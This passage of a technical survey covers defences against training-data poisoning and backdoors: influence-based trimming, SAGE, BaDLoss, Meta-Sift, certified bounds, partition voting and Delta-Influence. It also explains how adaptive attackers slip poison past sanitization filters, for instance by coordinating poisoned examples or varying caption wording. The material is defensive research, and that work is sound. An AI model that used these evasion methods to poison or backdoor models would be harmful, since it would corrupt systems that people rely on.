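Reporting results by group reveals such losses and lets the defender reject any deletion that harms a group too much, but it requires more data. For a group with 20 validation examples and 80% accuracy, the standard error is 9 points, so a fall to 50% would be noticeable but a fall to 70% might be chance. The defender can collect extra examples from small groups and give those examples less weight in the overall average.

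*DRoP* (2024), a paper on shrinking datasets rather than defending them, also calls for measuring how deletion affects each class. Its method trains a preliminary model, measures each class's error rate on held-out data, and keeps more examples from the classes with more errors. A defender should be careful with this rule, because poisoning may be the cause of a class's high error rate.

### Poisoned examples

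An attacker who can alter the validation set can make trimming delete clean data. The earlier example had training values of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10, a model that predicts their mean, and a validation value of 0. Suppose the 10 is poison and the attacker also changes the validation value to 10. The poison's influence score rises from −3.2 to +12.8, and each zero's score falls from +0.8 to −3.2. With a cap of three, the algorithm deletes three zeros, and the model's prediction rises from 2 to 5.

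A validation set taken at random from the training data would contain poison too. If one validation value in five is a 10, the validation mean is 2, which is what the poisoned model predicts. Every influence score is then zero, so the defender sees no reason to delete anything.

Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, measured how five defences that use trusted data perform when some of those data are poisoned.

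| Defence and its purpose | Measure | Clean trusted set | Contaminated trusted set | Poison in trusted set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector, finds poisoned images | Poison recall | 99.95% | 3.1% | 1 of 100 |
| MNTD, spots backdoored models | AUROC | 0.999 | 0.628 | 10 of 1,000 |
| Neural Cleanse, removes backdoors | Attack success rate | 18.8% | 62.7% | 30 of 1,000 |
| I-BAU, removes backdoors | Attack success rate | 12.6% | 81.8% | 8 of 1,000 |
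| MW-Net, reweights training data | Accuracy | 91.2% | 81.8% | 20 of 100 |

A single poisoned image made the frequency detector useless. MW-Net was much more robust. It is the closest of the five to influence-based trimming, since it chooses weights that make the model do well on the trusted set. With a fifth of its trusted labels wrong, it still beat the undefended model's 70.0%. But those labels were wrong at random, so their effects probably partly cancelled out. An attacker would choose errors that push the model in one direction.

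Human inspection doesn't guarantee a clean set either. Zeng and colleagues' annotators caught about 92% of flipped labels but missed over 86% of altered images with correct labels. They also rejected about 9% of clean images. If 100 of 1,000 images were poisoned, about 1% of the images that passed inspection would still be poisoned after a label-flipping attack, and nearly 10% after an attack that alters only the images.

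### SAGE: 22 verified examples

One response is to use so few trusted examples that an expert can study each one closely. SAGE, Han and colleagues' defence from October 2026, uses two clean images from each of CIFAR-10's ten classes and two confirmed poisoned images. The researchers first train a network on a separate dataset, CIFAR-100, to place similar images close together. SAGE then gives each training image $i$ a score:

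$$\hat g_i=\frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}\,g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}}$$

The sums run over the 22 verified images. The similarity between images $i$ and $j$ is $s_{ij}$, and $g_j$ is 1 if image $j$ is poisoned and 0 if clean. A larger $\tau$ gives the most similar images more weight. SAGE deletes every image with a score of at least 0.5. For example, suppose $\tau$ is 13 and an image has a similarity of 0.7 to each of the 20 clean images. If its similarity to both poisoned images is 0.9, its score is 0.57 and SAGE deletes it. If its similarity to both is 0.85, its score is 0.41 and SAGE keeps it.

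SAGE doesn't fit any parameters to the 22 images, which would be far too few to train a detector. Against three targeted attacks with 500 poisoned pictures each, it caught at least 480 on average and deleted no more than 2% of the training set. The attack success rate fell to 5% or less. Against four backdoors, the success rate fell from 90–94%, but only to 13–46%.

The mix of classes among the clean examples mattered more than the number of examples. When Han and colleagues chose the examples at random instead of balancing the classes, SAGE wrongly deleted about 1,500–2,200 clean images, up from about 200. It also needed about five confirmed poisoned images, rather than two, to find most of the other poisoned images.

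Finding even two poisoned images may be hard. If 1% of the data is poisoned and an annotator notices one poisoned image in seven, they would have to inspect about 1,400 images to find two, and would wrongly flag more than 100 clean ones. SAGE therefore suits a defender who has already investigated an attack. Han and colleagues also assume that the 20 clean images really are clean, and didn't test what happens if one isn't.

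### BaDLoss: 250 clean examples

BaDLoss needs no confirmed poison. It relies on the fact that models often learn poisoned examples unusually quickly or unusually slowly:

1. Include 250 trusted clean examples in the training set and train for 30% of the usual time.
2. Record every example's loss after each pass through the data. This list of losses is the example's trajectory.
3. Compare each trajectory with the 50 most similar clean ones, and average the logarithms of the distances.
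4. Delete the 40% of examples with the highest averages and retrain from scratch.

The researchers tested BaDLoss on datasets that contained several backdoors at once. On CIFAR-10, seven attacks together poisoned about 8% of the data. BaDLoss cut their average success rate from 81% to 8%, but accuracy fell from 91.8% to 88.4%. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million images, it cut the average success rate of five attacks from 89% to 16%, but accuracy fell from 58.0% to 54.5%.

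The clean examples help rank the data but don't show how much to delete. The researchers chose to delete 40% by looking at attack success on CIFAR-10, which a real defender couldn't measure, and used the same figure for the other datasets. Deleting only 10% of CIFAR-10, slightly more than the true poison fraction, left an average attack success rate of 82%. On ImageNet, where only 0.28% of the images were poisoned, nearly all of the 480,000 or so deleted images must have been clean.

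### Meta-Sift: finding clean data inside the poisoned set

Zeng and colleagues designed Meta-Sift for defenders with no trusted data. A model trained only on clean examples should do badly on poisoned ones, so the method looks for the split of the data with the greatest contrast. Let $B$ be the part to train on and $\hat\theta_B$ the resulting model. The ideal split solves

$$\max_{B}\sum_{i\notin B}\ell(x_i,y_i;\hat\theta_B)$$

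where $B$ must contain at least half the data and equally many examples from each class. Trying every split is impossible, so Meta-Sift trains a small second network that turns each example's loss into a weight between 0 and 1. It does this five times, applies the results to randomly cropped, rotated or blurred copies of the images, and averages the weights. The images with the highest weights in each class form the clean set.

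In tests of 12 attacks on CIFAR-10, Meta-Sift picked 1,000 images, none of them poisoned. Zeng and colleagues also tested five existing methods, and each did worse than random selection against at least one attack. Defences also worked about as well with Meta-Sift's images as with images known to be clean. I-BAU, for example, reduced one backdoor's success rate to 10.7% with Meta-Sift's images, 12.6% with known clean ones and 96.6% with a random selection.

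But a clean set isn't necessarily representative. Meta-Sift favours images that the model still handles well after random changes, which are probably typical of their class. A defender who validated on them could overestimate accuracy and miss harm to unusual cases. The ranking is also much less informative at the bottom than at the top. When Han and colleagues deleted the 1,000 images that Meta-Sift ranked lowest, they removed at most 105 of the 500 poisoned ones on average.

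### A mixture model with no clean set

Li, Miller and colleagues' own defence also needs no trusted data, and it decides how much to delete. It is meant for indiscriminate attacks that mislabel examples. It describes each class as a mixture of several clusters, and judges the description by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

$$\text{BIC}=\tfrac12\,k\ln N-L$$

Here $k$ is the number of parameters that describe the clusters, $N$ is the number of training examples, and $L$ is the log-likelihood, which measures how well the clusters fit the data. A lower BIC is better, so an extra cluster has to improve the fit enough to justify its parameters. The defence works as follows:

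1. Fit clusters to each class, using the number that gives the lowest BIC.
2. For each cluster, test whether moving its examples to better-fitting clusters, including those of other classes, would lower the BIC. The cluster itself can be removed or refitted to the examples that stay.
3. Make the change that lowers the BIC most, and repeat until no change helps.
4. Delete every example that has ended up in a class other than its label, and train the classifier.

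Mislabelled emails tend to fit this description, because a legitimate email labelled "spam" still resembles other legitimate emails. The researchers added 6,000 of these to about 17,500 correctly labelled emails. A linear classifier's accuracy fell from 95.2% to 75.0%, and the defence restored it to 93.3%. Without an attack, the defence deleted 789 emails that resembled both classes, and accuracy rose to 96.8%.

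The defence was less effective on harder data. With 20% poison in all 100 classes of CIFAR-100, it raised accuracy only from 46.9% to 48.6%, compared with 56.1% before the attack. Against a targeted attack that used correctly labelled poison, it cut the attack's success rate from 93% to about 46%.

These four methods replace a large trusted set with different assumptions.

| Method | Trusted examples | What it assumes instead |
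|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 20 clean, 2 poisoned | The remaining poison resembles the two known examples |
| BaDLoss | 250 clean | The model learns poison unusually quickly or slowly, and 40% is enough to delete |
| Meta-Sift | None | Poison is a minority in every class, and a model trained on clean data fits it badly |
| Mixture model | None | Clean data form clusters of the chosen shape, and poison fits another class better than its own |

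### Should the defender simply train on the trusted data?

De-Pois uses trusted data to generate synthetic examples. Li, Miller and colleagues object that a defender with enough clean data to do this might be able to train a clean classifier directly. De-Pois uses a fifth of the training set by default, which is 10,000 images on CIFAR-10. The objection is much weaker against BaDLoss, which uses 250 clean examples, or only 25 per class on CIFAR-10. Zeng and colleagues consider even 5% of a dataset too little to train a good model.

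Trimming is most useful when the defender has enough trusted data to evaluate a model but too little to train one. This is common because evaluation takes much less data. A defender can estimate the accuracy of a model of any size from 400 examples, with a standard error of about 2 percentage points, while training an image network from scratch can take tens of thousands. FR-Train's validation set is 5% of the size of the training data, which falls between these extremes.

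A public pretrained model can make trimming less necessary. If it separates the classes well, a simple classifier trained on its features may learn enough from a few hundred trusted examples. The defender should train that classifier too, and use the trimmed model only if it does better on the final test set. The defender can also combine the two approaches by choosing how much to trim, then adding the validation examples to the training data and retraining, which leaves the final test set as the only independent check.

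## What if the attacker expects the data to be trimmed?

An attacker who knows that the defender will delete suspicious examples can choose poison that the defender is likely to keep. Most of the experiments described so far don't include such an attacker. For example, Chhabra and colleagues tested their 2024 trimming algorithm against anchoring attacks from 2020, whose designers couldn't have planned for it. A good result against an older attack shows only that the defence stops that attack. A real attacker can choose from a practically unlimited range of attacks and needs only one that works.

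Security researchers usually assume that the attacker knows the defence, because a determined attacker can often work out how a system operates and the trimming methods in this literature are public.

### A limit on every attack at once

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, looked for a limit on the damage that any attack could do, including attacks nobody had thought of. Their analysis covers a defender who deletes every example outside some region $F$, such as film reviews that are too unlike the average review with the same label. The defender then trains a model with a bowl-shaped loss on the rest. If there are $n$ clean examples and the attacker adds $\alpha n$ poisoned ones, the worst possible test loss is approximately at most

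$$\min_{\theta}\left\{\frac1n\sum_{\text{clean}}\ell(x,y;\theta)\;+\;\alpha\max_{(x,y)\in F}\ell(x,y;\theta)\right\}$$

The first term is the model's average loss on the clean data. The second adds the loss on the poison, assuming the attacker puts all of it at the point in $F$ where the model's loss is highest. Poison outside $F$ doesn't appear because the defender deletes it.

The limit is approximate because it relies on two assumptions. One is that the model's loss on the clean training data is close to its loss on new data, which requires a large enough dataset. The other is that the clean examples outside $F$ have little effect on the model, so it doesn't matter that the defender deletes them too.

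In the earlier example, the eight clean values are 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3 and 8. If the defender keeps any value from 0 to 8 and the attacker can add two values, $\alpha$ is 0.25. The expression is lowest when the model predicts 3.2, which gives a limit of 13.2. The most harmful attack adds two more 8s, which moves the mean from 2 to 3.2 and raises the average squared error on the clean values from 6.0 to 7.44. This is below the limit, which is loose because it includes the model's error on the poison. The limit is tighter when the model can fit the poison and the clean data together.

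Steinhardt and colleagues applied the method to linear classifiers, with a filter that knew the true average of each class. On two image datasets, one of handwritten 1s and 7s and one of dogs and fish, no attack they tried raised the test error above 4%, even with poison equal to 30% of the clean data. The calculated limits on the error were 7% and 10%. IMDB film reviews were much easier to attack. Adding 3% poison raised the test error from 12% to 23%, although the filter still knew the true averages. The reviews contain about 90,000 distinct words, many of them irrelevant to whether the reviewer liked the film, so an attacker has far more ways to do harm with poison that stays inside $F$.

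A real defender has to estimate the class averages from data that may contain poison, and the attacker can use the poison to shift those estimates. At 30% poison, this raised the error on the handwritten digits to 40%, compared with at most 7% for a filter that knew the true averages. At 5% poison or less, the digit classifier was still safe.

Computing the limit also requires clean data. Researchers can use the limit to compare defences on known datasets before deploying them, but it can't guarantee the performance of a model trained on data that may already be poisoned.

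### Attacks designed to pass the filter

In *Stronger data poisoning attacks break data sanitization defenses* (2021), the same researchers, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, designed three attacks to get past five common filters at once. Two of the filters delete examples far from the average of their class. A third deletes examples far from their nearest neighbours, a fourth deletes examples that don't follow the main patterns of variation in the data, and the fifth deletes examples that the model fits badly, much as TRIM does.

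The attacker added up to 3% poison, and the defender deleted 5% of each class. The test error rose from 3% to 24% on emails labelled as spam or legitimate, and from 12% to 29% on the film reviews. The five filters had defeated every earlier attack the researchers tested. An improved version of the 2017 attack raised the error on the emails to only 10% when the defender deleted badly fitted examples.

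The defender trimmed enough messages to cover the poison. On the emails, 3% poison is about 124 messages, and the defender deleted about 213. But the filters ranked the wrong messages as suspicious, because the attacker had coordinated the poisoned messages so that each looked ordinary beside the others. This resembles masking, in which poisoned examples make one another harder to detect with influence scores.

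These attackers knew a lot, including the test data. The three attacks produced errors of 18–24% when the attackers knew the test emails and 11–19% when they didn't. The attacks were also less reliable if the defender trained the model differently than the attacker expected, because the filter for badly fitted examples then caught more of the poison. Keeping some details private can therefore help, but it doesn't guarantee protection.

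Koh and colleagues also warn against relying on a stronger penalty for large weights. Such a penalty reduces the effect of any single example, but it can also make a classifier more vulnerable, because the model is less able to fit a small group of poisoned examples without changing its other predictions.

### Trading damage for stealth in regression

In January 2026, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues studied how much damage an attacker gives up by making poison harder to detect. In their tests, the attacker chooses poisoned points to maximise

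$$w\times\text{damage}\;-\;(1-w)\times\text{detectability}$$

Damage is the model's error on validation data, and detectability measures how far the poison departs from the clean pattern. The weight $w$ sets the balance between the two. An attacker with $w=1$ cares only about damage, while one with $w=0.1$ cares mostly about staying hidden. The researchers rescale both quantities because otherwise one can dominate the other.

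The experiments covered linear regression on loan interest rates, heart disease, house prices and the energy use of appliances, with training sets of 253 to 9,868 examples. They also covered small neural networks on the first two datasets. Poisoned examples made up 0% to 45% of the training data. The attacker knew the training data and the type of model but not the defence, so the attacks were stealthy in general but not tailored to any particular defence.

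To compare defences, they calculated the gain from using each one:

$$\text{gain}=\frac{E_{\text{undefended}}-E_{\text{defended}}}{E_{\text{undefended}}}\times100\%$$

where $E$ is the test error. If a defence raises the error from 0.20 to 0.25, its gain is −25%.

Stealthier attacks did less damage to an undefended model, as expected. But when the attacker cared mostly about stealth, most defences produced a worse model than training on the poisoned data with no defence. Even against attackers who made no attempt to hide, some defences helped only while poison made up less than about 15% of the data.

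A small example shows how TRIM can do worse than no defence. Suppose the attacker adds two 0s, identical to the genuine 0s, to the same eight clean values. Without a defence, the mean falls from 2 to 1.6, an error of 0.4. If the defender runs TRIM with the correct budget of two, it ends by deleting the 8 and the 3, both genuine, whatever subset it starts from. The mean of the remaining values is 0.625, an error of 1.375. TRIM increases the error because the attacker pulled the mean towards the most common values, and TRIM then deleted the values that were pulling it back.

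Carnerero-Cano and colleagues found the same thing when fitting a line to artificial data. TRIM deleted several clean points and no poisoned ones, and the resulting line was further from the correct one than a line fitted without any defence. TRIM also has trouble when there is a lot of poison, because the model moves so far towards the poisoned points that the clean points have the larger residuals. In one artificial example this began at about 24% poison, even though TRIM was given the exact number of points to delete.

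In every test on real data, the researchers made TRIM, SEVER and other defences that require a trimming amount delete 40% of the points, because poison could reach 45%. At 10% poison, at least three quarters of the deleted points must have been clean. Some of the negative gains therefore come from deleting too much, and the experiments don't separate this from the effect of stealth.

DUTI, one of the defences, looks for the training points that most affect the error on a small trusted set, much as influence-based trimming does. It performed well on three of the four datasets and badly on house prices, where it had only eight trusted examples. These results are encouraging for trimming that uses validation data, but the attacker hadn't tried to fool DUTI.

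The researchers' own defence, BayesClean, needs neither a trusted set nor a trimming amount. It fits a model that also estimates how uncertain its predictions are, and deletes points whose labels fall outside a range based on that uncertainty. Poison makes the predictions less certain, which widens the range. BayesClean did better than most of the other defences once poison exceeded 20–30% of the data, including against stealthy attacks. These attacks weren't designed to beat BayesClean either, so it is unknown how well it would withstand an attacker who knew about it.

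### Does evasion weaken the attack?

TraceGuard, the filter for captioned images, looks for patterns that poisoned examples share. Li and colleagues expected that removing those patterns would also weaken the attack, and they tested this with attackers who knew exactly how the filter works. The attackers altered the poisoned images, varied the wording of the captions, or did both. The table gives averages over three training runs.

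| Attack | What the attacker changed | Attack success without filtering | Poison recall | Attack success after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP++ | Nothing | 87.4% | 100% | 4.2% |
| BadCLIP++ | Wording, four versions | 87.3% | 100% | 9.0% |
| BadCLIP++ | Images and wording, four versions | 8.1% | 1% | 10.2% |
| Text-Guided Backdoor | Nothing | 26.5% | 100% | 1.6% |
| Text-Guided Backdoor | Wording, two versions | 33.9% | 12.7% | 16.5% |
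| Text-Guided Backdoor | Wording, eight versions | 11.5% | 29.3% | 28.8% |

As the researchers had hoped, hiding the poison weakened BadCLIP++. Changing only the wording didn't hide it. Changing the images as well hid almost all of it, but the attack then succeeded only about 8% of the time even without a filter. For a third attack, MP-Nav, altering the images lowered the filter's recall from 100% to 75%, but it also lowered the success rate without filtering from 94% to 4%.

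Text-Guided Backdoor kept its strength. With two versions of the wording, TraceGuard's recall fell from 100% to 12.67%, and the attack success rate after filtering rose from 1.55% to 16.49%. TraceGuard also deleted 9.9% of the clean data, up from 5.3%, and the model's score on its ordinary task after filtering fell from 51% to 33%.

The attack's success rate varied widely between training runs. With two wordings and no filter, it averaged 33.9% with a standard deviation of 18.9 points, so it isn't clear that the change made the attack stronger. With eight wordings, the attack did better after filtering than before, but the spread was again too wide to say that filtering helped it. This variation doesn't affect the fall in recall, because TraceGuard filters the data before training starts. Hiding from the filter weakens some attacks but not all, and a more persistent attacker might find a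 way to hide BadCLIP++ without weakening it as much.

### Manipulating influence scores

Influence scores depend on the trained model as well as the data, and two models can make almost the same predictions but produce very different scores for the training examples. *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* measures how much an attacker could exploit this if they controlled the training of the model used to compute the scores.

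In one set of tests, using linear classifiers on three image datasets, the attacker tried to give a chosen training image the highest score in the whole dataset. The attacker succeeded for 64–88% of the 50 images chosen from each dataset, while lowering the model's accuracy by no more than three percentage points. Some examples are harder to promote than others, and the researchers proved that some datasets contain an example that no logistic regression model would rank near the top.

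The fairness tests, in which the defender reweights the training data, used records of income, credit risk and reoffending. The attacker changed the scoring model's parameters without changing any of its yes-or-no predictions, so a check of its accuracy would have shown nothing wrong. The final model's demographic parity gap was up to 16% larger than with honest scores, while its accuracy was similar.

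An attacker who can only poison the training data doesn't have this much control. A defender who receives the model from someone else can check whether it is at a minimum of the training loss, as the influence formula assumes. A model that the attacker has moved away from the minimum should fail this test.

### Letting separate models vote

Some defences accept that poison will get into the training data and limit how much each poisoned example can do. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, divide the training data among many models and let the models vote:

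1. Use a fixed rule to assign each example to one of $k$ parts. The rule may look only at that example.
2. Train a separate model on each part.
3. For each new input, return the class that gets the most votes.

Adding or removing one training example changes only one part, and so at most one vote. Suppose 50 models classify a picture, with 30 votes for "cat", 14 for "dog" and 6 for other classes. At worst, a poisoned example turns a vote for "cat" into a vote for "dog", which narrows the 16-vote gap by two. After seven such changes the vote is 23 to 21, and "cat" still wins. An eighth makes it 22 to 22, and the result depends on the rule for ties.

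In general, let $n_c$ be the number of votes for the winning class $c$ and $n_{c'}$ the number for another class $c'$. The prediction can't change unless the attacker adds or removes more than

$$\left\lfloor\frac{n_c-\max_{c'\ne c}\big(n_{c'}+t_{c'}\big)}{2}\right\rfloor$$

examples, where $t_{c'}$ is 1 if $c'$ would win a tie against $c$ and 0 otherwise. The brackets mean rounding down. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because the altered version may belong to a different part from the original.

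The defender can calculate this number from the votes of models trained on the data as received, without guessing the poisoning budget or having clean data. If the certificate for a prediction is 8 and the attacker added no more than eight examples, the clean data would have given the same prediction, though that prediction could still be wrong. The defender still doesn't know whether the attacker added more than eight, so the unknown budget matters when deciding how far to trust the result.

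This certificate applies to each prediction separately and requires no assumption about how the clean data are distributed, unlike the 2017 limit, which concerns average loss. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that it also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger wouldn't cause errors in models trained on clean data.

The main drawback is lower accuracy, because each model is trained on only a small part of the data. The last column of this table shows how many examples an attacker can add or remove with at least half of the test images still classified correctly.

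| Training data | Number of models | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST digits | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| German road signs | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| German road signs | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |

On CIFAR-10, each of the 50 models is trained on about 1,000 images and is right only 56% of the time. Voting raises accuracy to 70%, but ordinary networks in the experiments described earlier reached about 95%. Half of the voted predictions can withstand nine changes to the 50,000 training examples, while the attacks in those experiments typically altered 500. Using more models raises the largest possible certificate, which is about $k/2$, but makes each model worse. On CIFAR-10, increasing the number of models from 50 to 250 reduced both accuracy and robustness.

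The results are much better if the defender can assume that the attacker changes only labels. Each model can then learn what the images look like from the whole training set and take only the labels from its own part. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi reached 89% accuracy, and half of the predictions could withstand 392 flipped labels.

Later work varies how the data is shared among the models. In bagging, each model learns from a random sample, and the guarantee holds with a stated probability. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improves the certificates by reusing each example in several models according to a fixed plan. Much larger gains may not be possible. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs $m$ clean examples to predict accurately, no defence can withstand more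 than roughly $N/m$ poisoned examples in a training set of $N$. If so, voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided its models use the learning method that needs the fewest examples. Withstanding more poison would then require methods that learn from less data.

### Limiting when the poison arrived

A certificate that covers nine poisoned examples is little use if the attacker can easily add nine thousand, and someone who can post text online or open many user accounts may be able to do so. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, therefore measure an attack by when its poison arrived, with no limit on the number of poisoned examples. An attack's earliness is how long before the end of data collection it started, and its duration is the time from its first poisoned example to its last. If collection ends in December and the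 poison arrived from March to May, the earliness is 10 months and the duration is three, counting the first and last months.

This works only if the attacker can't directly set an example's date. A company usually knows when its users submitted their data, and a news site records when it published each article. An attacker can still choose when to act, and can delay a genuine example by blocking it and submitting it again later. Dates from the web are less secure, because someone who buys an expired domain might be able to replace old pictures while a dataset still lists them under their original date. The defender can avoid this by using the date the data collector first saw the content.

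Wang and Feizi defend against such attacks with another vote. At the end of each month, the defender trains a new model on the last $m$ months of data, and the latest $k$ models vote on each prediction. Poison that arrived over $d$ months can affect at most $d+m-1$ of these models. If 12 models vote and each learned from two months of data, a three-month attack can affect at most four of them. The attack could turn a vote of 10 to 2 into a tie, but it could only narrow a vote of 11 to 1 to 7 to 5, so that prediction would stand however many examples the attacker added.

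An attacker who started early and never stopped could affect every model, and the guarantee would offer no protection. The defender also has to rely on models trained on data from short and sometimes outdated periods. Wang and Feizi built their test from 191,939 news headlines published over 71 months, which a model must sort into 41 categories. The news site used most categories in only some of those months, so some of the voting models would never have seen the correct category for certain headlines during training.

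### Why these guarantees don't cover influence-based trimming

The voting certificates hold because a poisoned example can affect only a known number of votes. Influence-based trimming has no such limit, because the defender scores every example using one model trained on all the data. A single poisoned example can therefore change every score, and so the whole list of deletions. In the earlier regression example, the poison at $(10,10)$ made the other poisoned example look helpful. If the defender trims the data first and then divides what is left among the voting models, one poisoned example could change the training data of many models, and the counting argument fails.

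The 2017 limit doesn't apply either, because it requires a description of the region $F$ that the defender keeps, and with influence scores that region moves whenever the attacker changes the poison. Steinhardt and colleagues could handle a moving region only approximately, and only for one filter based on class averages.

The counting argument still holds if the defender divides the data first and then trims each part separately, using a fixed validation set. Each model still depends only on its own part, because trimming is just a step in training it. The certificate guarantees the vote but doesn't show that trimming improved anything. On CIFAR-10, the influence scores would come from models that are wrong almost half the time. An attacker who poisoned the validation set could also affect every part at once, which the certificate doesn't cover.

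## When is it enough to remove only some of the poison?

Trimming rarely catches every poisoned example. Removing only some of them can be enough when each deletion undoes part of the damage, but other attacks keep working until the defender has removed almost all of the poison.

### Swapped labels and backdoors

Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, compared two attacks on CIFAR-10. The first swapped the labels on half the cats and half the dogs, altering 5,000 of the 50,000 training pictures. The second planted a BadNets backdoor in 500 pictures. They then supposed that a developer had found a random share of the altered pictures, deleted them and retrained.

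With the swapped labels, accuracy on cats and dogs rose steadily as the developer found and deleted more of the mislabeled pictures. With the backdoor, accuracy on pictures with the trigger didn't improve at all when the developer found less than 80% of the poison, and finding 80% still didn't remove the backdoor. The results were similar on medical scans, and when the attacker had poisoned only 0.2% of the data. The tests also assumed that the developer never deleted a clean picture by mistake, which is optimistic.

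The effect of wrong labels depends on how many correct ones there are. After the swap, half of the 5,000 cat pictures have the label "dog". If the developer finds and removes half of the mislabeled ones, correct labels outnumber wrong ones two to one among the remaining cat pictures. Accuracy is also an average over many test pictures, and each deletion can help the model classify some of them correctly.

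A backdoor has no such competition, because clean pictures don't contain the trigger. Suppose a model gives the attacker's class a probability of $\sigma(w-5)$ when the trigger is present. Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $w$ is the weight the model has learned for the trigger, and 5 is the strength of the evidence for the correct class in the rest of the picture. If $m$ poisoned pictures remain and training adds a penalty of $w^2/2$, the best weight satisfies

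$$w = m\,\big(1-\sigma(w-5)\big)$$

| Poisoned pictures left | 500 | 100 | 50 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the attacker's class | 98% | 92% | 86% | 71% | 50% | 24% |

Deleting 80% of the 500 poisoned pictures lowers the probability only from 98% to 92%, so the model still predicts the attacker's class. The attack fails only when fewer than 10 poisoned pictures are left. The number of clean pictures doesn't appear in the equation, so adding more of them wouldn't help. In a real network the other weights change too, but the example shows how a backdoor can keep working after most of the poisoned pictures are deleted and then fail suddenly.

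A developer who knows only part of the poison may do better by repairing the model directly. Goel and colleagues tested selective synaptic dampening, which shrinks the weights that matter far more to the known poison than to the rest of the data. It removed the backdoor when the developer had found just 10% of the poison, but accuracy on other CIFAR-10 pictures fell by 8.9 points. It did not fix the confusion caused by swapping cat and dog labels. The researchers' measurements suggest that the method worked only on the backdoor because the backdoor depended heavily on a few weights, while the confusion was spread over many.

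### When a few examples do most of the harm

In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) studied targeted attacks that slightly alter 500 CIFAR-10 pictures. For each attack, they tried different combinations of those pictures to find the smallest set that made it work, and called the pictures in that set effective. The other poisoned pictures couldn't make the attack succeed without them, so a defender could stop it by removing only the effective ones.

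In gradient matching, an attack on networks trained from scratch, only about 40 of the poisoned pictures (8%) were effective. In bullseye polytope, about 90% were effective when the victim trained only the last layer of a pretrained network.

A poisoned picture works only if its gradient is similar to the one the target picture would have with the attacker's label. An attacker who can change a picture only slightly often can't match that gradient when the whole network is training, because it has so many components. Matching it is much easier when only the last layer is training.

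Yang and colleagues found that effective pictures become isolated early in training. Their gradients move away from those of their own class, and because each one started as a different picture, they don't resemble one another either. EPIC, the defence based on this finding, drops isolated examples while the model is still learning:

1. Train the model for a warm-up period.
2. In each class, choose representative examples whose gradients together cover the class as well as possible. The researchers used 10–30% of the data as representatives.
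3. Assign every example to the representative with the most similar gradient.
4. Drop any representative that has no example assigned to it except itself.
5. Continue training, and repeat steps 2 to 4 at intervals.

With EPIC, the defender has to choose how many representatives to use but not how many examples to delete. In the original tests, EPIC reduced the success rate of gradient matching from 45% to 1%, though accuracy fell from 95.0% to 90.3%. Against Sleeper Agent, a backdoor with a hidden trigger, success fell from 79% to 12% and accuracy from 94.4% to 88.3%. Against bullseye polytope on a pretrained network, success fell from 86% to 1% with no loss of accuracy.

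In Han and colleagues' later test, described earlier, EPIC caught nearly all of the bullseye polytope poison but didn't fully stop the attack. EPIC could also fail if an attacker gives the effective pictures similar gradients, so that they form a cluster and none is isolated. Yang and colleagues expected this to be demanding for the attacker but left it for future work.

### Tracing the poison from one mistake

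A defender who has seen the attack succeed once can use that mistake to look for the examples behind it. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Influence*, do this with influence scores. Ordinary scores can already rank training pictures by how strongly they support a wrong prediction, but many clean pictures rank highly too. Delta-Influence therefore checks what happens to each score when the test picture changes:

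1. Compute every training picture's influence on the wrong prediction.
2. Blur, rotate or recolour the test picture, and pair it with a random label.
3. Compute the scores again and record how much each one has changed.
4. Repeat with several different alterations.
5. Delete the training pictures whose scores fell by more than a set threshold in nearly every case, then retrain.

Poisoned pictures support one particular mistake, so their scores fall sharply when the label changes. Clean pictures' scores show no consistent pattern, and few fall every time. Changing the label and changing the picture both help. With only the label changed, the method still found most of the poison in the backdoor tests but flagged many more clean pictures. It missed much of the poison when only the picture was changed.

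The tests used BadNets, gradient matching (also called Witches' Brew) and a frequency trigger, which adds a faint pattern across the whole picture. The table compares Delta-Influence with EK-FAC and TRAK, two influence estimates designed for large networks. Each cell gives poison recall, then precision (the share of deleted pictures that were poisoned).

| Dataset and attack | TRAK | EK-FAC | Delta-Influence |
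|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, frequency trigger | 71%, 1.4% | 100%, 2.9% | 100%, 13.3% |
| CIFAR-10, gradient matching | 50%, 1.0% | 17%, 0.8% | 19%, 3.3% |
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 94%, 1.9% | 67%, 2.8% | 99%, 17.6% |
| CIFAR-100, frequency trigger | 97%, 0.5% | 97%, 0.9% | 100%, 2.9% |
| CIFAR-100, gradient matching | 48%, 0.2% | 47%, 0.4% | 62%, 2.1% |
| CIFAR-100, BadNets | 100%, 1.4% | 70%, 3.2% | 97%, 37.3% |

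After retraining, Delta-Influence reduced attack success to below 5% in all six cases, and EK-FAC did so in three. Both methods found all of the frequency-trigger poison on CIFAR-10, but EK-FAC was less precise, deleting about 17,000 pictures, a third of the dataset, compared with about 3,800 for Delta-Influence. TRAK's precision against gradient matching was 1.0%, no better than random deletion, since 1% of the pictures were poisoned.

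The attacks differed in how much poison the defender had to remove. The frequency-trigger attack still worked unless a method found nearly all of its poison. BadNets weakened as methods found more of its poison, so Li, Li and colleagues considered it relatively easy to remove. Goel and colleagues, however, had seen no benefit when less than 80% of the poison was found. The two groups used different networks and trigger patches, which may affect how much poison must be found before a backdoor fails.

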